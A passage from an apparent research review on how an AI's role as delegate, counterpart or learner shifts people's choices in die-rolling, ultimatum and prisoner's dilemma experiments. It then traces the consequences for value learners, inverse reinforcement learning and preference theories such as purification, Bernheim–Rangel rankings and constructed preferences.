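This result is good evidence against self-interest as the explanation, but much weaker evidence against deliberation. The researchers treat the choice that earns the participant the most as the deliberate one, but a person can think carefully and decide that an AI should turn down unfair offers. To test for intuition more directly, they could have some participants answer under time pressure and others after a compulsory wait. If intuition drives the refusals, people who have to wait should refuse less often.

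Their next experiments suggest that the change does require some thought. Privacy rules increasingly require companies to tell people about AI training and ask for their consent. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to the training and choose whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed, but most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Only those who read it refused unfair offers more often.

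Participants who skipped the explanation didn't change their behaviour, which suggests that just knowing about the training doesn't make people feel watched and behave better. However, participants chose whether to read it, and those who did may already have cared more about what their answers teach an AI. A second experiment compared short and long explanations, but reading times and changes in behaviour were similar for both, so it doesn't settle whether reading the explanation made people stricter.

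In the earlier experiments, an on-screen message reminded participants in every round that they were training the AI. The message may also have hinted at how the researchers expected them to behave, and they had only a few cents to lose by going along. Most people using an app get no such reminder and probably don't read the terms. The shift may therefore be common among the few who read them but rare otherwise.

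### After the training stops

For the 2024 paper, researchers invited participants to a second session and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still refused more unfair offers than those who had not. If people refused unfair offers only to teach the AI, L would have fallen to zero in this session, and the responder in the example would have gone back to accepting 3 dollars. According to Government Technology, the second session took place two or three days after the first, which had lasted about five minutes.

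Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. That is possible, but a few minutes is a short time to form one. Someone who rejected 3 dollars out of 10 in the first session may also want to be consistent in the next, or the first session may have changed her idea of a decent offer. Offering her 30 dollars out of 100 could help to distinguish these explanations. If she has only got used to pressing "reject" when offered 3 dollars, she should accept, but if she now thinks 30 percent is too little, she should refuse.

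Whatever the explanation, telling people that the training has ended doesn't immediately restore their earlier behaviour. It is less clear how long the change lasts. A few days is much longer than a five-minute task, but still too short to establish a lasting change of character.

### From a bot to the next person

People played the same game again in that second session. Behaviour towards a machine can also carry over to a person who wasn't involved. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two preregistered studies with 4,171 American adults. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner and then ten more with a new one.

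Harrell and Traeger described the first partner as either a bot or a person, but it was always a simple program. It cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or copied the other player's previous move (tit for tat). The new partner was always a real person. This let them separate the effect of believing the first partner was a bot from the effect of how that partner played.

They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so a 60 percent chance gives odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.74 lowers those odds to 1.11, or a chance of about 53 percent. The table shows how the first partner affected the odds of cooperating with the new partner, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

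| First partner | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Described as a bot, not a person | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.64) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.89) |
| Played tit for tat, not at random | 3.11 (2.09 to 4.56) | 1.93 (1.51 to 2.38) |
| Always cooperated, not at random | 1.86 (1.24 to 2.66) | 1.60 (1.26 to 1.98) |
| Always defected, not at random | Similar at first, then lower | Similar at first, then lower |

In Study 1, someone who would otherwise have had a 60 percent chance of cooperating with the new person had about a 42 percent chance after playing with a supposed bot. But both players in each new pair came from the same condition, so people who had just played with supposed bots were paired with each other and could make each other less cooperative. They were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real, which would be a reason to cooperate less.

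Study 2 matched people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. The effect of the bot label was smaller but still clear, so Study 2's estimate is more reliable. It may be too low, because the researchers adjusted for how often each participant had cooperated with the first partner. People who cooperated with a bot as often as others did with a person are probably more cooperative by nature, which would hide part of the effect.

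The first partner's behaviour mattered about as much when people thought the partner was a bot as when they thought it was human, so the effects of label and behaviour can be multiplied. In Study 2, people who had just played with a tit-for-tat bot started with odds of cooperating about 1.4 times as high as people who had played with a supposed person choosing at random (0.74 for the bot label × 1.93 for tit-for-tat play). A bot's good behaviour can therefore more than offset the effect of the bot label, at least for a while.

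Good influence from a partner faded faster than bad influence. In Study 2, the benefit of a tit-for-tat partner was gone by the fifth round, and the benefit of an always-cooperating partner by the third. The effect of an always-defecting partner appeared by the fourth round and lasted through the final round.

Harrell and Traeger suspected that people feel less empathy towards a bot and carry some of that into their next interaction. In Study 2, they asked participants how much compassion they felt for the first partner and how hard they tried to see things from its point of view. Participants reported less of both for a bot. Adjusting for both moved the odds ratio for the bot label from 0.74 to 0.82, about a third of the way to no effect on a logarithmic scale. However, the researchers randomly assigned the bot label but not empathy, and people who feel for a stranger before a game may be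 kinder to everyone.

### An unfair AI and the next unfair person

An AI's unfairness may also make people more tolerant of unfairness between humans. In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), participants first received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a person. In a second game, they could then give up some of their own money to punish someone who had behaved selfishly.

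| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair person | Punished after an unfair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| 3, with real consequences | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% |

Rates were probably much lower in the first experiment because the later ones added a fair player, who gained when participants punished the unfair one. People in the later experiments may have chosen the costly option as much to help the fair player as to punish the unfair one. Either way, participants were less willing to pay for fairness after encountering an unfair AI. The gap was about 10 percentage points both before and after ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't seem to depend on how familiar people are with AI.

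Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that people blame an AI less than a person for the same unfair split, and that someone who blames less is less eager to punish the next offender. Similarly, Harrell and Traeger found that in the later rounds, people cooperated more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed person who did the same. They suggest that people may accept behaviour from a bot that they wouldn't accept from a person, but also that players may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating.

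The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper implies that the AI makes people indifferent, but their comparison fits another explanation just as well. People treated unfairly by another person may be angry and punish the next selfish player more than usual, while those treated unfairly by an AI may punish as much as usual. Harrell and Traeger point out that nobody in this kind of experiment met a neutral or generous AI, so any contact with an AI might have the same effect. Adding one group that plays only the second game and another that first receives a fair share from an AI would separate these possibilities.

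## What a value learner gets wrong when it ignores the AI's role

Any choice in these experiments could become data for a value learner, a program that estimates what people want from what they do. Its records may show that someone cheated or refused an offer, but not whether an AI was the delegate, the counterpart or the learner. None of the game experiments tested a value learner, so the mistakes described here are inferred by putting the published figures into the model that value learners usually use.

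### From choices to values

The usual model assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. The more utility an option has, the more likely they are to pick it:

P(option) = exp(λ × utility of the option) / sum of exp(λ × utility) over all the options

Here λ measures how reliably choices follow preferences. If λ is 0, the person picks at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always picks the best option. (Computer scientists usually call this parameter β, but in this report β already stands for the discomfort of being ahead.) To infer her preferences, the program starts with many possible utility functions and gives more weight to those that make her observed choices likely.

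*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that this model covers many kinds of behaviour, including corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. The modeller has to specify the options the person had and what each would lead to. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so her choice is evidence that she preferred a stopped robot to whatever it was about to do.

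Chatbot developers use the same model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people say which of two answers is better. With only two options, it is a binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), so the log odds of choosing one answer over the other equal λ times the difference in their utilities.

In the ten-roll die task, reporting only sixes earns 25 cents more than the truth. If m is what honesty is worth to a person, in cents, then

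log-odds of cheating = λ × (25 − m), so m = 25 − (log-odds of cheating) / λ

### First illustration: one population, four values

The table applies this formula to the honesty rates that Köbis and colleagues found. It treats cheating as a single option and sets λ to 0.1, with money measured in cents, so someone who would be 10 cents better off by cheating does so 73 percent of the time. This value of λ is an assumption chosen only for illustration.

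| Who reports | Share honest | Log-odds of cheating | Inferred value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | −2.94 | 54 cents |
| A program following rules | 75% | −1.10 | 36 cents |
| A program trained on example data | 50% | 0 | 25 cents |
| A program with a goal | 15% | +1.73 | 8 cents |

In Study 1, the researchers assigned people to the four groups at random, so the groups should have valued honesty about equally before they saw their interface. A program that ignored the interface would infer that the groups value honesty very differently. The size of the differences depends on λ, but the ranking is the same for any positive λ. If λ is 0.05, the estimates range from 84 cents down to minus 10 cents, as if people who use a dial would pay to be dishonest.

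Part of the gap comes from modeling the dial as two options when it has seven positions. If λ is still 0.1, each notch away from accuracy adds about 4 cents, and every dishonest position has the same moral cost, the seven-option formula puts the value of honesty at about 18 cents instead of 8. Correcting the number of options therefore reduces the error, but 18 cents is still far below 54.

### Second illustration: a decline in honesty that never happened

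Now suppose a program sees a mixture of reports. At first, 10 percent come from people who set a goal on a dial and 90 percent from people who report for themselves. Measured honesty is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 15% = 87%

Some years later, the dial has become popular and accounts for 60 percent of the reports:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 15% = 47%

Measured honesty has fallen by 40 percentage points and the inferred value of honesty from 44 cents to 24, although nobody's values have changed. The example assumes that people who switch to the dial behave like those in the experiment. If the people who would have cheated anyway switch first, the decline starts more slowly.

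*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that when chatbot developers pool many people's comparisons, the resulting score depends partly on how they sampled, so it isn't a neutral "human preference". The survey is concerned with whose preferences count, but the score also depends on which interfaces people were using. If somebody recorded the interface, developers can easily correct for it by comparing judgments made through the same one.

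Recent methods that allow for differences between people don't automatically solve the problem. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models a population of human types, each with its own "intrinsic" reward function (utility function), and infers a new person's function from a few of her choices. If those choices were all dial settings, the program could easily mistake an ordinary person for a dishonest type. The modeled reward can vary with the prompt, so it could account for the AI's role, but only if the prompt mentions that role.

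### The opposite error

When people know that an AI is learning from their choices, the mistake goes the other way. Take the responder from the earlier example, whose α (how much she minds being behind) is 0.5, and who values the lesson that a refusal gives the AI at L dollars. In the choice model, her log-odds of accepting s dollars out of 10 are

λ × (s − α(10 − 2s) − L)

If a program leaves out L, its estimate of α becomes

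α + L / (10 − 2s)

If L is 2 dollars, her answers to offers of 3 dollars suggest an α of 1 instead of 0.5. A program that used this estimate to bargain for her would reject 3 dollars, even though she would accept it when there is nobody to teach.

The program could in principle detect its mistake if the lesson were worth the same for every offer. With L fixed at 2 dollars, the estimate of α is 0.75 for offers of 1 dollar and 1.5 for offers of 4, whereas a real α would be the same for all offers. But the value of the lesson probably depends on the offer, since refusing a nearly equal split teaches an AI little about fairness. Suppose the lesson is worth 4 dollars to her when she refuses an offer of 1 dollar, 3 when she refuses 2, 2 when she refuses 3 and 1 when she refuses 4. Her answers to these offers then match exactly those of someone with an α of 1 who isn't teaching anybody, so the program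 can't tell the two apart, however much of this data it has.

Treiman and colleagues conclude more generally that people's behaviour during training need not match their baseline preferences. Developers may find this harder to correct than the effect of an interface. Some people use dials and others don't, so their choices can be compared. But everyone who knowingly supplies training data knows that an AI is learning, so the data contain no choices made without that knowledge for comparison.

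People may also teach an AI things they don't believe. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that methods for combining many people's preferences typically assume honest feedback, but people have a reason to misreport their preferences if that pulls the trained system towards what they want.

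### Why recording the context is not enough

The obvious remedy is to add a context variable to the model, so that the program estimates a separate value of honesty for each interface. It would then predict that 95 percent of people are honest when they report for themselves and 15 percent when they set a dial. This is enough if the developer only wants to predict behavior.

As in the earlier model of felt responsibility, choices reveal only c × r, a person's moral cost times the share of the responsibility she feels. That product is not enough for an AI that has to act for people in new situations. For the dial, it is 8 cents, which fits at least two quite different combinations of c and r.

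| Reading of the dial result | Moral cost (c) | Felt responsibility (r) | Honest once people feel fully responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People feel less responsible | 54 cents | 0.14 | 95% |
| The act seems less like a lie | 8 cents | 1 | 15% |

Suppose a company adds a box that users must tick to confirm that they are fully responsible for whatever the program reports, and ticking it does restore their sense of responsibility. On the first reading, nearly all the cheating by people who would be honest on their own disappears, while on the second, nothing changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that when a reward function is inferred from observed behaviour, which is what inverse reinforcement learning does, several reward functions often fit even unlimited data. According to the paper, this is harmless when they all lead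 to the same outcome, but the two readings here lead to very different ones.

The choice between c and r is one case of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. A man who eats chocolate every day may love chocolate and plan well, or hate it and reliably do the opposite of what he wants. Watching him longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

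Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as that the man wants nothing and just behaves as he does. These results hold for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define. They argue only informally that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than the absurd ones.

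In an appendix, they add something very like a context variable, a yes-or-no marker for whether somebody has manipulated the person, say with a misleading advertisement. The marker rules out the idea that she acts the same way in both cases, but three explanations survive. Applied to the dial, which is not their example, they would be these:

- She really does care less about honesty when she uses a dial, and acts accordingly.
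- She cares as much as ever, but the dial stops her from acting on it.
- The dial overrides her judgement and, by coincidence, makes her do exactly what she now wants.

Few people would take the last one seriously. Choosing between the other two partly means deciding which behaviour should count.

People work out what others want all the time despite this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, so developers have to build them in. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. The choice model is already one such assumption, since it excludes the man who reliably does the opposite of what he wants.

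But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show mathematically that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Their result doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

Better predictions don't guarantee better inferences either. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) construct a small data set for which the model that better predicts people's behaviour is worse at inferring what lies behind that behaviour. The better predictor gives the true answers a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model (after correcting an arithmetic error in the paper). A developer who tested context variables only by how well they predict choices could therefore pick the wrong model.

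### People who teach and programs that don't notice

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as part of the solution rather than a nuisance. It describes value learning as a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to show it, even if she has to give something up to do so.

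In one example, an office needs paperclips and staples. A person can make two items while a robot watches, and the robot can then make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she values staples slightly more.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this choice at face value infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.90. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.10 from the robot's. One of each is her better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). Someone working alone would have a reason to choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

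Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from what would earn them the most, to communicate better. They tested this only in simulations, where teaching demonstrations led the robot to better estimates than expert demonstrations did. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve such games and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In their solutions, the person teaches and the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching.

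Treiman and colleagues' participants departed from what would earn them the most, but their behavior only partly fits the theory. An ideal teacher would consider how the AI will use the lesson, but some participants refused low offers even when this would teach the AI to refuse low offers from them. The theory also assumes that the person's reward never changes.

Some people teach and others don't, and a program can draw the wrong conclusion if it misjudges which kind of person it is watching. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. A person who isn't teaching takes the grass half the time if it is allowed, and always keeps to the pavement if it isn't. A teacher always takes the grass if it is allowed. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start and the robot sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes she isn't teaching,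 it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes she is teaching, it rules this out, and it will be confidently wrong whenever the grass is allowed and an ordinary walker happened to choose the pavement.

They prove that, when the person and the robot want the same thing, a robot that takes a teaching person's actions literally does at least as well as one that sees teaching in the actions of a person who isn't teaching. The proof assumes only that the robot does the best it can given its model of the person, and that a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as a person who doesn't.

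They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would share in the learner's earnings. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the program that took behaviour literally did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people are inconsistent teachers, since the teaching model described only 70 percent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did.

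This gives developers a reason to take choices literally by default, but no reason to trust the result. The learner in that experiment was another person, not an AI, and the teachers all wanted to convey facts about tiles. In the ultimatum game, taking refusals literally inflates α.

### Watching the same person in several roles

Developers could collect choices from the same person when she reports for herself, when she delegates, and when she deals with a machine. This would separate differences between people from differences between roles. For example, if the people who use a dial are less honest to begin with, they should also be less honest when they report for themselves.

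Jeon and colleagues' formula combines several kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, on the assumption that a single reward function lies behind them all. A learner that carelessly applied it to equal numbers of self-reports and dial settings would average the two. It would put honesty at 55 percent overall and its value at 27 cents, which describes neither role.

Their formula allows a different λ for each kind of behaviour, but in the two-option version this can't reconcile the results. Someone who usually reports honestly must value honesty at more than 25 cents, and someone who usually cheats must value it at less, however reliable or careless either is. With seven dial positions, a program could try to treat the settings as nearly random, but too many people turned the dial all the way up for that to fit.

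So the program needs another quantity that varies by role, and somebody has to decide what it means. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) offers one interpretation, in which a person's underlying preferences stay fixed and the context changes only how much each feature of the situation matters. A hot stove makes it more important that a robot keeps its distance, but the person's wish for safety stays the same. Twelve participants taught a robot their own preferences in this way. For honesty, the method would mean assuming that people always value it equally and that a dial only makes it less prominent. That may well be right, but it is a normative assumption, not something the method discovers.

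Observing someone in several roles also changes what she does. The principals who wrote to both a person and a chatbot may have wanted to look consistent, and people who had trained an AI kept refusing low offers afterwards. Varying the order of the roles and leaving time between them would reduce these effects.

### Asking people what they believe

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against a very confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her call fits both explanations, so we can't infer her goal without knowing who she thinks will win. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories: Disentangling Goals from Beliefs* (2024) concerns the same difficulty.

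This problem comes up constantly in games with machines. In the earlier example, a dictator gives money to a machine only if βq is above 0.5, where q is the probability she assigns to a person receiving the money. If she says q is 0.3, her refusal to give reveals nothing about β, because even the largest β that Fehr and Schmidt allow would not make her give. If she says q is 0.9, her refusal implies that β is below about 0.56. A developer who asks people about their beliefs can therefore tell which of their choices are informative about β.

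Asking people what they believe works less well if they believe what suits them, as von Schenk and colleagues found with the machine's earnings. Paying for accurate answers might help. Niszczota and Antoniou's method of paying people to guess the most common opinion could show whether a role changes what people think is acceptable. Felt responsibility, which would separate the two readings of the dial, is the hardest to measure by asking, because there is no correct answer to pay for and the questions about moral emotions that Köbis and colleagues asked produced no clear pattern.

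### Recording the interface

A record of the interface should include its name and, in Jeon and colleagues' terms, the options the person saw and what she could expect each to do. This information raised the estimate for the dial from 8 to 18 cents. For someone training an AI, the consequences of a refusal include the offers the AI may make later as well as the money she loses now. A program with that information could at least include L in its model.

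The record should also show which other interfaces the person could have used. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of interface a "meta-choice" and suggest learning from it. Someone who picks a vague dial when she could have written exact rules may want to cheat. But about half of the participants in Study 2 delegated to the machine whichever interface they had, so choosing a machine is weak evidence of a wish to cheat. Many people probably choose an interface because it is quick.

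### Acting without knowing which reading is right

If no data can determine which values a person holds, a program can keep every interpretation that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the best worst-case result across those interpretations. Suppose an AI reports ten die rolls for someone who values honesty at either 8 or 54 cents. Cheating would leave her 17 cents better off in the first case and 29 cents worse off in the second, counting the moral cost. Honest reporting would leave her no better or worse off in either case, so under this rule the AI should report honestly.

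This rule is only as good as the list of readings. It also accounts only for what the principal wants, so it would protect a tax office or a charity only as far as she cares about them. The algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli develop is narrower than the rule, since it only compares two given ways of acting.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by all these remedies, that there is a stable set of values to find. If people form their preferences partly by dealing with an AI, the system helps produce the signals it learns from, and it may satisfy people's wishes by changing those wishes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a 2024 framework, Dynamic Reward Markov decision processes, that lets a person's reward function change over time and under the AI's influence.

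Such a framework can represent what happened to the people who kept refusing low offers after the training ended, but it can't determine whether the AI distorted their sense of fairness or helped them find it.

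## Which of a person's differing choices should count as their values

An AI that acts for someone has to choose one course of action, even if that person has chosen differently in different roles. Economists faced this problem long before AI, when they found that people's choices depend on how a question is framed. They and others have proposed at least four answers, and three imaginary people help to show what an AI would do under each.

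- Dora reports her own die rolls truthfully, but turns the dial to full profit when a program reports them for her.
- Max gives a person 5 of his 10 dollars, but gives nothing to a machine whose earnings go to nobody.
- Tessa accepts 3 dollars out of 10 in an ordinary ultimatum game, but refuses the same offer when her answer trains an AI.

Dora, Max and Tessa are composites, because most of the experiments compared different people in different roles. Suppose each has an assistant that has watched them in both roles and now has to act for them. Dora's assistant must report her next ten rolls, Max's must divide his next 10 dollars, and Tessa's must answer the next 3-dollar offer she receives.

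### One preference behind the distortions

Perhaps Dora has a single view about honesty, and one of the two situations stops her from acting on it. Many behavioural economists reason this way. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to make people better off by their own standards. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

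They accept that purifying preferences sometimes works. Energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest one. Hardly anyone would say that these customers like paying more. Other economists have used statistics to purify preferences. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. They fit a model in which the patient misjudges probabilities and is especially averse to losses, remove both biases, and choose the treatment using the corrected preferences. A value learner could handle the dial in the same way, by estimating how much it lowers honesty and adding that amount back.

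Infante and colleagues object that we often can't tell which choice is distorted. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show which figure, if either, is mistaken. Dora's choices are just as hard to interpret. The dial may hide her honesty, or it may remove the embarrassment that otherwise hides her willingness to cheat.

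Imagining a perfect reasoner doesn't settle the matter either. Infante and colleagues describe Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. If knowing everything about cake and fruit doesn't lead him to rank one above the other, which it may not, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye. Likewise, a Dora with the same abilities would know exactly what the dial does and might still feel that turning it isn't quite lying.

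According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and nobody has explained how this inner agent comes to have consistent preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification needs no inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't help to choose between the two Doras, because someone who always cheats is as consistent as someone who never does.

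Purification works better for Max if his mistake is about a fact. Suppose he gives a machine nothing because he has persuaded himself that nobody receives its earnings, when somebody does. Kőszegi and Rabin, whose method Infante and colleagues also review, propose working out what a person would have chosen with correct beliefs. An assistant that knew who received the money could do this for Max without deciding which of his feelings are genuine.

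### Counting only the choices that hold everywhere

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, don't look for an underlying preference at all. They describe each choice as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition. This is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person should ignore, such as which option is the default. They then define a ranking, P*, based only on what she chooses:

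x P* y if she never picks y when x is available, whatever the condition d

They prove that this ranking is never circular, and that no other ranking that always respects people's choices distinguishes between more options. Bernheim argues elsewhere that both alternatives, inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly, have serious conceptual problems.

P* gives almost no guidance in Dora's case. She picks the honest report under one interface and ten sixes under the other, so P* ranks neither above the other. If she never reports less than she rolled, the assistant shouldn't either, but it still needs to know whether to report honestly or claim ten sixes.

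P* gives Tessa's assistant more guidance. People who had trained an AI went on refusing low offers after the training ended, so suppose Tessa's α, which measures how much she minds being behind, appears to be 0.5 before the training and 1 afterwards. By the Fehr–Schmidt formula, she refuses anything below 2.50 dollars before and anything below 3.33 dollars after. Bernheim and Rangel show that when a person has consistent preferences under each condition, and any set of options can occur under any condition, P* ranks one option above another exactly when the person prefers it under every condition. Her assistant should therefore refuse 2 dollars and accept 4, but P* doesn't determine whether it should accept 3.

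This depends on which features of a choice count as ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The moment of choosing is ancillary because it concerns the person who chooses.

This test suits AI assistants well because they make decisions for somebody else. If nobody gets the machine's money, that is true no matter who divides Max's 10 dollars. Giving 5 dollars to a person is therefore a different option from giving 5 dollars to nobody, and his two choices don't conflict. Similarly, a refusal during training teaches the AI something even if it comes from Tessa's assistant. Her choices conflict only if she keeps refusing after the training has ended.

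A problem with the test is that the assistant can't learn from it whether to lie for Dora. What bothers her may be telling the lie herself. If we therefore describe her options as "a false report by me" and "an honest report by me", the assistant faces different options, and her past choices provide no guidance about them. If we leave her out of the description, her choices conflict and P* gives no answer.

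Bernheim and Rangel do allow a planner to disregard some choices, mainly those in which the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they looked the wrong way, not because they want to be hit. But Dora seems to know what the dial does. Asking her which way of choosing she prefers may not help much, because Bernheim and Rangel would treat that preference as just one more choice. They see no compelling reason, based on choice alone, why it should overrule the others. Most participants in two of Köbis and colleagues' studies said they would rather do such a task themselves next time, but on this view that preference doesn't settle the question in favour of the honest Dora.

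Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" and say that disregarding suspect choices amounts to purifying the data. Bernheim and Rangel would rather accept ambiguity than resolve it with an arbitrary judgement, but they admit that their ranking becomes very coarse when choices conflict severely. The large gap in honesty between people's own reports and their dial settings is surely such a conflict.

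*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement among such approaches to two principles that are hard to reconcile when a person's choices depend on the context. One is that what is good for her doesn't depend on the context. The other is consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that her own choices determine what is good for her.

### Values that people build as they choose

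Perhaps Dora has no settled value of honesty for the assistant to find. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of psychological research, Slovic argues that many preferences don't exist until people are asked about them and construct them while answering.

His main evidence is that people rank the same options differently depending on how they have to answer. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets:

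| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose, but on the size of the prize when they set a price. Economists who doubted the result tried larger payoffs and better explanations of the task, but the reversals persisted.

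Slovic reports that people give a feature more weight when they have to answer in matching terms. For example, they give prizes more weight when the answer is a price. The dial's labels refer to profit but not lying, so they may similarly make people think more about money. Researchers could test this by labeling the dial with the number of false reports instead.

If the dial does work this way, neither version of Dora is the real one. A 2006 research collection edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also called *The Construction of Preference*, examines whether people must sometimes form preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. An assistant can still help someone form them well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, writing about how to value the environment, say that survey designers should act as architects who build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who dig one up. Dora's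 assistant could show her the rolls, the report each setting would produce and who would pay for the difference, then ask her to decide and explain why.

Some evidence counts against this view. Slovic notes that economists eventually got rid of the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. These people may have had preferences all along and needed practice to act on them. But they may equally have learned to be consistent from the penalties, in which case the market built their preferences too.

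Slovic also limits his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Reporting a number truthfully is none of these, and most adults have had decades of practice at it. Training an AI is much less familiar, so Tessa may well have formed her idea of a decent offer while doing it. Deciding what to give a machine is also unfamiliar, so the same may well be true of Max. Dora's honesty in her own reports is more likely to be a settled value, although she may not have settled how to apply it when setting a dial.

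### Norms for the assistant's job

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that people construct their preferences, and add that they draw on reasons and on values such as honesty and helpfulness. But they don't think an AI should aim to satisfy preferences. When someone's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. They argue that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these norms. They prefer this to adding up everyone's preferences, partly because people hold different values and use AI for different purposes.

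This gives Dora's assistant a clear answer if the norm resembles the one for accountants, who may not falsify a client's return even if the client asks. The assistant can report Dora's rolls honestly without working out which of her choices reflect her real values.

The norm also protects anyone the lie would harm. If Dora cheated in every role, an assistant following P* would cheat for her. An assistant using purification would do the same if careful reasoning didn't change her mind, as would one that helped her think it over if she still wanted to cheat. None of these approaches gives any weight to a tax office or a charity unless Dora does. For an AI that acts for millions of people, this gap seems more serious than uncertainty about what any one of them really wants.

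Norms help less with the other two. A good assistant should tell Max if somebody would receive the machine's money, but that doesn't determine how much he should give. A good bargaining agent should get Tessa a deal she would want, but that still leaves the original question of whether she would want 3 dollars. Norms can rule out some actions, but to choose among the rest, the assistant still needs to know what the person prefers.

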